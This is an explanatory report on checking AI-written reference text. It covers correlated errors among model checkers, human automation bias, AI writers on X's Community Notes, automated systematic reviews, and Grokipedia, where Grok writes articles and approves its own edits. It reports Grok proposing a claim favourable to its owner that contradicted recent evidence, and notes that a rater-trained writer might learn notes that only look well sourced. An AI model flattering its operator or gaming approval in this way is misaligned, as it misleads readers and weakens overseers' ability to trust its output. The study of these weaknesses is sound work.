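If a model gets 70% of its answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 84% of the accepted answers will be right. If the checker instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, only about 72% of the accepted answers will be right.

Checkers from another model family brought the largest gains, and self-checking brought the smallest. Models that were better at answering were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checking may have added little because newer models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from the Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The gains were highest for mathematics and logic, where a checker can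 rework the steps, and lower for factual recall, which is closer to encyclopedia writing.

In the experiment with planted errors, one Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Opus reviews found 42.7%. Song also tried two GPT-5.4 reviews, which did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 texts with complete data, they found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. Much of the mixed pair's improvement over two Opus reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

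The results also depended on the kind of text. On tutorials, every review by an outside model scored higher (F1 of 30–42%) than every review by Opus (17–25%). On code, Opus did best when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session. An encyclopedia entry is more like a tutorial than code, so a strong outside reviewer looks like the better choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher overall than Opus did in a single review of its own text.

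Outside reviewers also raised false alarms about things they didn't know. By a rough keyword count, these made up 9.4% of their false alarms, and in most of them the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. An encyclopedia that covers recent events would be especially vulnerable to this, because a reviewer with older training data might reject a true claim as invented.

### Errors shared across developers

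Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

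Models can agree confidently on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, and gave it consistently when asked again. The comparison covered only 46 questions, too few to establish how often this happens.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models on a task much like claim checking. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in a pair supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

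Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors coincided with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if errors are independent. For k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their φ is 0.391, both miss the same error about 10% of the time. The 12% in the example at the start of this section corresponds to a φ of 0.5.

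When the nine models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli chose many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so the rate is probably lower for clear claims about dates or names. But even on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli estimated that groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

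*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure for ten open models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

### How model graders inflate quality

Shared errors also raise the scores that models give one another. Kim and colleagues used each judge model's answers as the answer key for a test, so any mistake the judge shared with another model counted as correct. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

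The same thing can happen when a model grades an encyclopedia. If 10% of the claims are wrong, and the grader accepts all the right claims and 60% of the wrong ones, the measured accuracy will be 96% instead of 90%.

Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text or similar text higher than independent judges would, can raise the score further. It is difficult to measure because a strong model's text may deserve a high rating. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other models as the independent judges and finds that the style of a response and the judge's training data both affect the bias. But if the independent judges favor the same style as the model under test, the measurement will miss that shared preference.

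Averaging the scores of several models leaves their shared biases in place. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how models behaved matched the models' descriptions of themselves, but human ratings of the same samples did not. A project that checked only whether the judges agreed with each other would have taken their ratings as confirmed.

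### MAVEN: a sceptic, a defence and a judge

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, describe a team of agents that questions a draft before accepting it. A planner and several drafting agents first produce a combined answer. Then the review begins:

1. A sceptic lists questions about the draft's facts, logic and causal claims.
2. A responder defends the draft.
3. A researcher checks the disputed claims and compares its findings with the defence.
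4. A judge accepts the draft, sends it back for revision or orders a new plan.

The loop runs for up to three rounds. The researcher opens no sources. Like the responder, it relies on what its model learned in training, so any "evidence report" the judge cites is drawn from the model's own recollection. In the main tests, every agent ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

One test question was whether goldfish are harder to care for than isopods, a group that includes woodlice. The first draft gave the correct answer, yes, with practical reasons. The sceptic demanded the biochemistry of the nitrogen cycle, the researcher supplied it from memory, and the judge rejected the draft for leaving it out. The final version gave the same answer with more technical detail, none of it checked against a source.

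Yao and colleagues used 300 questions from each of four public tests. They counted correct answers and had GPT-4o score the explanations from 1 to 100.

| Test | Right answers, model alone | Right answers, MAVEN | Factual score, model alone | Factual score, MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 95.7% | 96.3% | 83.0 | 93.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 85.7% | 90.0% | 87.5 | 90.9 |
| HaluEval | 96.3% | 98.3% | 94.2 | 98.1 |
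| StrategyQA | 81.3% | 82.0% | 85.5 | 92.7 |

MAVEN got 23 more questions right out of 1,200, and 13 of those were in TruthfulQA. Its factual scores rose by 6.3 points on average, and its scores for richness and structure rose by 9.1. These scores aren't necessarily inflated, since an explanation can improve while the answer stays the same. But a grader that rewards detail would also give the goldfish revision a higher score whether or not the added biochemistry was right. Five doctoral students using the same criteria as GPT-4o also preferred MAVEN's explanations to those of four other systems, but they weren't asked to count factual errors.

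Removing the review loop lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA and by about 5 on StrategyQA. On OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, the system then scored below the plain model, so the loop had partly made up for losses from the earlier planning and drafting. The loop can't explain much of the gain on HaluEval, because MAVEN sends simple questions down a shorter path, and 96.3% of HaluEval's questions took that path.

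Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the sceptic sometimes overcorrects or pushes the system into a non-committal answer. The questioning also uses many tokens. StrategyQA questions, most of which went through the full process, took about 44,800 tokens each.

### The value of model review and the remedies tested

Model review is worth having because a model can reread every article after each change, while people would have to choose a sample. This is practical because a fresh review takes about 5,000 tokens by Song's estimate, a tenth or less of what the writing session used. A model can also apply the same written criteria each time, though the results may vary. In three runs of the same fresh review, the same model found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors.

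Adding more reviewers has limited value. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 90% of the independence that nine did. The best single judge roughly matched the full panel on one set of sentence pairs and beat it on the other tests. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or combining votes in another established way, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

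In the planted-error experiment, hiding the original request from an outside reviewer raised F1 by 2 to 3 points for the two Gemini models and didn't change it for GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether the differences were due to chance.

The better-supported choices are to review in a fresh session and to use a strong model from another family. Waites's engine uses fresh sessions for review but runs all its agents on one model family. Checking claims against their sources also helps because the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory, but two models can still misread the same passage.

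Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each grader against trusted answers, separately for every model it grades. For an encyclopedia, people would have to provide those answers by labeling a sample of claims. The sample should include claims that every model accepted, because those contain the errors the models share.

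## Where people review and what they catch

Agents can write far more than people can check. WikiCrow, for example, wrote a gene article in about eight minutes. If a person needs two minutes to check a claim against its source, an article with 150 claims takes five hours to check. A thousand such articles take 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Few operators can pay for that, so most have to choose what people will review.

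### Six points of review

| What people review | What they can catch | What gets past them | Hours for 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and source list | Wrong scope, weak or missing sources | Misreadings of good sources | 250 |
| Outline | Missing, needless or unbalanced sections | Wrong claims | 170 |
| Every claim in each draft | Unsupported claims, slanted emphasis, some omissions | Errors in the source itself | 5,000 |
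| Claims that a checking agent flags | Errors the agent noticed | Errors the agent passed, omissions | 440 |
| Random sample of 300 published claims | The overall error rate | Nearly every individual error | 10 |
| Corrections from readers | Errors that readers recognise | Errors on pages that few experts read | 80 |

The hours are illustrative, based on 15 minutes for a brief, 10 for an outline, and 10 for each of 500 corrections from readers. The row for flagged claims uses the earlier example of a checker that catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 5% of right ones, in drafts where 5% of claims are wrong.

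An early review saves work because one decision affects many sentences. A person who reads the source list for an article on a bridge can add the official inquiry into a collapse, or remove a tourist board's website before the agent takes ten claims from it. In Waites's engine, a person could have stopped the impossible assignment at this stage by noticing that the source was a failed search. At the outline stage, a person can delete the "Legacy" section from an article on a bridge that opened last year. But an agent can still misread a source even with a good brief and outline.

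Someone who reads the whole draft can notice when it gives one successful trial nine sentences and three failed trials half a sentence. Most reviewers won't spend five hours on a page, though. In ten minutes, without opening the sources, they will find contradictions, awkward sentences and claims that conflict with what they already know, but they will miss a wrong date that looks plausible.

Reviewing only flagged claims cuts review time by more than 90%. In the example, the 1,000 pages contain 7,500 wrong claims, and the checker misses 1,500 of them, which no one then reviews. More than half of its flags are false alarms, so reviewers need to be free to reject a flag.

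Corrections from readers arrive after the error has misled someone, and popular pages probably get most of them. Each correction also has to be checked, and Grokipedia gives that job to the model Grok. An operator can also review the process instead of the text, as Wikipedia does when it approves bots before they run.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

These estimates assume that reviewers notice the errors in front of them. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this less likely. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how people edit AI-written scientific text, describes how this bias can lead to errors of commission, such as approving an agent's wrong date, and errors of omission, such as missing a wrong date because the checking agent raised no flag.

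*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public for errors of commission. Participants made their own identification, then saw advice, in some cases from an AI. Abandoning their own answer for wrong advice counted as automation bias, which occurred in 9.0% of cases among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. But the cadets seemed at least as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. Participants had also formed their own answer before seeing the machine's. Most editors lack this advantage, because they read a finished draft and see the agent's answer, such as a date, first.

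In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected a model's readings of emissions tables. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Those with a negative view sometimes changed correct readings, but they were more accurate overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same experiment, which had 2,784 participants, and adds that people corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra effort. An editing tool that lets reviewers approve a claim with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it would discourage corrections in the same way.

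The evidence on first impressions is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. But in *Bias in the Loop*, the model's accuracy in the first three tables had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. Showing new reviewers a few bad drafts may therefore not be enough to make them careful.

Automation bias also seems to depend on whether reviewers know and care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work. This favours having a nurse or doctor review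 a medical article rather than a general-purpose reviewer, but none of these studies measured how often experts miss errors in an encyclopedia draft.

Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the text can make them harsher. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators gave identical German theses lower marks when they were labeled as AI-written. Harsher reviewers may object to sound claims as well as wrong ones, so they aren't necessarily more accurate.

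A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of those experiments predate current models, but if a checking agent compares dates with sources more accurately than tired editors do, letting the editors overrule it freely may add errors. Their time may be better spent on scope and emphasis, which the agent judges poorly.

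### Community Notes: models propose, people decide

The largest public test of people approving machine-written factual text is on the social network X. Its Community Notes are short corrections, usually with sources, that appear beneath misleading posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's. Since September 2025, AI writers may also propose notes, which are labeled as AI-written. People's ratings decide which notes X shows, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

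The rating rule is designed to prevent one political side from approving its own notes. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". *Community Notes by X* explains that the algorithm models each rating as a sum of four terms:

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i(rater) is higher for people who rate generously. The algorithm uses a person's past ratings to infer f(rater), which in practice closely follows political leaning. A note that appeals mainly to one side has a large f(note), positive or negative. i(note) measures how much a note appeals to both sides, and X shows the note only if this score is high enough.

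Suppose two notes each have 100 ratings, 90 "helpful" and 10 "not helpful". On the first note, all the "helpful" ratings come from the left and all the "not helpful" ratings from the right. On the second, 90% of the raters on each side chose "helpful". Let μ be 0.5, let f(rater) be −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and ignore differences in raters' generosity. The model fits the first note's ratings with f(note) = −0.5 and i(note) = 0, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. It fits the second note's average of 0.9 on each side with f(note) = 0 and i(note) = 0.4. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike, but this rule strongly favours the second.

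The actual algorithm also pulls every i(note) toward zero, and a note needs many good ratings to overcome this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical minimum as 10 ratings for a "helpful" status and 5 for "not helpful". Notes without either status stay at "needs more ratings", and X does not show them.

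An AI writer must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before volunteers see its work. For example, at least 95% of the notes must have working links. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all the notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. An encyclopedia could similarly let an agent publish more pages only after people had approved enough of its earlier ones.

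### AI notes against human notes

The newest comparison, by Miller and colleagues, covers 2–29 June 2026. They work on Community Notes and report on their own AI system, the Community Writer. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, so a note it proposed was about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as one from the other writers, human and AI combined. When both it and another writer had a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

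People still covered posts that the AI writers did not. Among posts with a shown note, 30% had proposals only from people and 42% had proposals only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues say human notes often do well on topics that move fast or require nuance.

Three other analyses give the share of proposed notes that X showed:

| Source | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
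| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* and De, Slaughter and colleagues' *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compare all AI notes with all human notes, but the two groups covered different posts. People can write notes on any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, which may be more likely to end up with a helpful note.

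Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The human notes seemed to do better, but two-thirds of the human notes on posts that also had an AI note were submitted first. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

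To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note got the better rating 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. These results show a small advantage for one AI writer, despite its label.

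A note rated helpful can still be inaccurate. Raters who criticised a note could say why, and they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the model had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Raters who liked a note chose good sources as a reason more often for AI notes (58.2%) than for human ones (51.2%). Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined.

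The Community Writer is also designed to win raters' approval. Its developers trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful. Other models reject drafts that are unlikely to succeed, and another deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. This spares volunteers from rating notes that would probably fail, and the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings. But a model trained on raters' approval could also learn to write notes that only look well sourced. An operator would need a separate accuracy check to detect this.

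AI writers' share of visible notes has grown quickly. In an early count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator. If one of them makes a systematic error, volunteers will see it repeatedly.

### When a model revises from people's suggestions

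X also lets people suggest changes to a draft instead of only rating it. In its collaborative notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and comment, and Grok decides whether to produce a new version. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

The notes improved with feedback, and those with seven or more versions improved most. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of editorial ones, but only 1.2% of value judgments. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable. De and colleagues used models to classify the suggestions and to decide whether Grok had adopted them, though people checked a sample of the classifications.

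Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, far below the rates for other notes. One reason was that many reviewers didn't return to rate later versions. Of the people who rated the first version, 40.9% rated the second and 21.7% the fifth. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for a human note. The posts these notes were written for may also have been harder or less visible, since 76.5% of them had no other proposed note. An encyclopedia that rewrites a page after every comment could have the same problem, because reviewers may have approved a version that has since been replaced.

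Community Notes uses many people to review short pieces of text, so its method is hard to copy for long articles and better suited to disputed sentences. If ten people each spent two minutes on every claim, a 150-claim article would take 50 person-hours to review.

### Systematic reviews: models extract, people arbitrate

A systematic review gathers every study that answers a medical question. Typically, two reviewers independently decide which papers are relevant and copy the results into a table, then settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer. A model can replace one or both of the first two, and people then settle the disagreements.

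Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues built otto-SR, a system of language models that does the screening and extraction. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared it with people working in pairs. Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects. These are the results from June 2025:

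| Measure | otto-SR | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search finds 5,000 papers, of which 100 are relevant. At these rates, otto-SR would keep 97 relevant papers and 103 irrelevant ones, while the human pairs would keep 82 and 93. A person who checked the 200 papers otto-SR kept could easily remove the irrelevant ones but would not see the three relevant papers it had missed. Somebody would have to look at a sample of the 4,800 rejected papers to find those.

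Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from the Cochrane Library in two days, which they equate to about 12 years of one person's work. These are the developers' own tests, though. Cao describes the people in the comparison as graduate-level researchers, so experienced review teams might have done better. UBC Wiki lists the models as GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both much less capable than the models of late 2026. A later version of the abstract adds a third task, judging each study's risk of bias.

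Another extraction system, an open-source one based on OpenAI's o3 model, reached 74.9% sensitivity and 75.3% accuracy on papers held back for a later test. After its developers adjusted the method, its average accuracy on a different set of papers was 96.3%, similar to manual extraction. They concluded that it could help a human reviewer extract text but couldn't yet replace one for extracting numbers. Accuracy depends on what the system has to extract, so otto-SR's 93.1% is not a general rate for such systems.

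In tests of appraising published studies, models working alone did worse than people. The tests also paired a model with a person and left some items for a second person to arbitrate. On a checklist for how fully a review reports its methods, the pair left 25–35% of the items to the second person and got 89–96% of the rest right. On a harder form, which rates how closely a trial resembles ordinary medical practice, they left 71–76% and got only 80–86% of the rest right. This saved a lot of work on the checklist but little on the harder form, and on both it left errors in items that nobody checked again.

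### What happened to review when output doubled

The best long-term evidence on review under pressure concerns software code rather than encyclopedia articles, but the work is organised in a similar way. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues normally review it before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

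| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so this doesn't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention. The loss of coverage is clearer, since by these figures roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

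After the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites another analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-written change. But these measures can miss defects that take longer to appear. Encyclopedias have even less protection, because a wrong date does not fail a test or crash a program as bad code may.

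The company is also an unusual case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. For an encyclopedia, this could mean that a person always checks articles on medicines and living people but audits only a sample of those on minor planets.

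### What a sample of 300 claims can establish

In a sample audit, people check a random sample of published claims to estimate the error rate of the whole work. At two minutes each, 300 claims take 10 hours. The probability that a sample of n claims contains no errors is (1 − e)^n, the same formula used earlier for page errors, where e is the error rate. For 300 claims, this probability is 5% when e is about 1%. If reviewers find no errors in 300 claims, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free claims and 100 hours.

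The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in the claims they check. If they catch only 70%, they find errors at 0.7 times the true rate, and the limit rises to 1%/0.7, or about 1.4%. An operator can estimate the catch rate by adding claims with known errors to the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, though the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. At 56%, the limit would be about 1.8%. Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, in which case even that limit would be too low.

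Most audits will find some errors. If an audit finds six errors in 300 claims, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. An operator who finds six errors one month and three the next doesn't have good evidence of improvement.

The claims should come from across the whole work because errors tend to cluster. Checking two complete pages of 150 claims each would be quicker but more likely to miss the errors. In the earlier example, the average error rate was 1% but about two-thirds of pages had no errors, so two randomly chosen pages would contain none about 44% of the time. A random sample of 300 claims from a large number of such pages would contain no errors only about 5% of the time.

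Checking the sample corrects few errors directly. If 1% of the claims on 1,000 pages are wrong, there are 1,500 errors, and the reviewers will see about three of them. Tracing the cause of each of those three can still uncover others.

An operator can check a claim against its cited source in two minutes, but usually needs longer to find a second source that could show whether the claim is true. If that takes ten minutes per claim, checking all 300 claims takes 50 hours. An operator could check 60 claims this way in the original 10 hours, but finding no errors in them would only show that the error rate was below about 5%.

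## Grokipedia, where a model is the final editor

xAI's model Grok writes Grokipedia's articles and makes the final decision on corrections that readers suggest.

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Version 0.2 soon let anyone suggest edits (*Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, 2025). DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026) reports that the landing page showed a total of more than six million articles by August 2026, and cites an estimate of 6.7 million visits that June. Several of the most detailed studies cover only the launch version, which had about a seventh as many articles.

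### Copied pages and rewritten pages

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, explained the method on a podcast a few days after the launch. According to EDMO's *Elon Musk’s latest move*, he had asked xAI to have Grok review Wikipedia's million most popular articles, add to or change them, and delete whatever was wrong. Grokipedia's articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok", with the number of weeks since the check.

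Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the launch version, and matched them by title with Wikipedia's. xAI had put a footer crediting Wikipedia on 56% of the Grokipedia articles. To compare the texts, the researchers cut each article into short overlapping passages and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. On a scale where identical passages score 1, pages with the footer averaged 0.90 against their Wikipedia counterparts, and pages without it averaged 0.77.

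A page without a footer may still contain text copied from Wikipedia. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no footer, but its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) examines which Wikipedia pages xAI took and which of those Grok rewrote. Its statistical model separates the effects of a page's views, references, recent edits and recent reverts (edits that undo another editor's work). Page views mattered most for inclusion. With the other factors held equal, a page with few views had a 0.5% chance of appearing on Grokipedia, compared with 83% for a page in the most-viewed group.

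Grok was most likely to rewrite Wikipedia pages with many references. It was also more likely to rewrite disputed pages than quiet ones, but less likely to rewrite popular pages when other factors were held equal. Hadad and colleagues counted a page as rewritten if it lacked the footer, so they would have put the Mejia page in the wrong group.

Mohammadi and Yasseri, researchers at Trinity College Dublin, compared nearly 18,000 much-edited pages on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) summarises the results. About a third of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, and the rest were substantially different. The rewritten articles were longer and had fewer references per word. In subjects such as religion and history, they also cited news outlets further to the right.

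None of these comparisons measures accuracy. A page becomes less similar to Wikipedia when Grok corrects a mistake, and also when it adds one.

### What Grokipedia cites

xAI has not published how Grok finds and chooses its sources. Musk said that it would research whatever was publicly available on the internet, and researchers have had to work out the rest from the reference lists.

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the lists from the launch version with Wikipedia's ratings of 880 websites. Wikipedia's volunteers sort sites into categories that include "generally reliable" and "generally unreliable", and they blacklist the worst.

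| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site, counting only topics where Grokipedia has no footer | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Because people who think Wikipedia is biased will object to using its ratings as the standard, the researchers repeated the comparison with scores that combine several expert ratings of news sites. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, a smaller difference than under Wikipedia's ratings but in the same direction. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, an arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia, though the study was independent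 of it.

Sites with very low scores received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. Even one such citation matters in an article about vaccines, because it can introduce a false claim.

In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared a later version of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, using 1,000 of Wikipedia's most revised articles that also had a Grokipedia page. They used Gemini Flash 3.6 to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's share of academic works was 2.7 times Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share of user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's, and its share from campaigning organisations and think tanks was 2.7 times as high.

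The gap in academic sources appeared in every subject, though it was smallest in science and technology:

| Subject | Academic share, Wikipedia | Academic share, Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| History and society | 36% | 14% |
| Geography | 29% | 12% |
| Science and technology | 35% | 25% |
| Culture | 14% | under 5% |

This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Books probably explain part of the difference, because Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books or without a link, and a count of websites misses those. The two studies' citation counts also differ. At launch, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources per article as Wikipedia, but in the 2026 sample it had fewer, an average of 257 citations against 337. Wikipedia's most revised articles have unusually long reference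 lists, and xAI had changed Grokipedia's text since launch, so the figures don't establish a decline in Grokipedia's citations.

The sorting was reliable only for clear cases. When Gemini and a second model agreed on a citation's type, two human coders usually did too. When the models disagreed, the coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time, so the line between news and opinion is uncertain.

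The type of source doesn't settle whether it is right, and someone has to open a citation to find out whether it supports the claim. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, did this for some Grokipedia passages that differed from Wikipedia. In the article on the Canadian singer Feist, Grokipedia had added that her father died in May 2021. The date may be right, but the cited source was a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs, which could not have reported it. On the page for Adele's song "Hello", several references were Instagram reels with unattributed commentary. PolitiFact chose passages where errors seemed likely, so its examples don't show how common such problems are.

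### How Grok decides on an edit

To suggest a change, a reader highlights some text and fills in a form with a summary and, optionally, proposed wording and sources. Grok reviews the suggestion, approves or rejects it with an explanation, and makes any approved change. Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes. In the first few months, half of the suggestions received a decision within about three minutes.

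CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, collected the suggestions from a live feed on the site.

Some of Grok's refusals looked sensible. It proposed adding to the page on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition because it would favour "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance". Grok also suggested adding to Musk's page that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although the latest batch, released the day before, mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok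 accepted that suggestion.

When Grok reviews its own suggestion, it is likely to miss the errors it made in writing it, as happened with the same-model reviews described earlier. Grok rejects a third of suggestions, so the review isn't a formality, but that rate isn't evidence that the rejected suggestions were worse than the accepted ones.

The acceptance rates don't show whether Grok is consistent either. A 70% rate could result from careful decisions about good and bad suggestions, or from nearly random ones. To measure consistency, researchers would have to submit the same correction several times, with different wording and on pages about people from different parties. They would also have to submit some false corrections to see how many Grok accepted. None of these studies did this.

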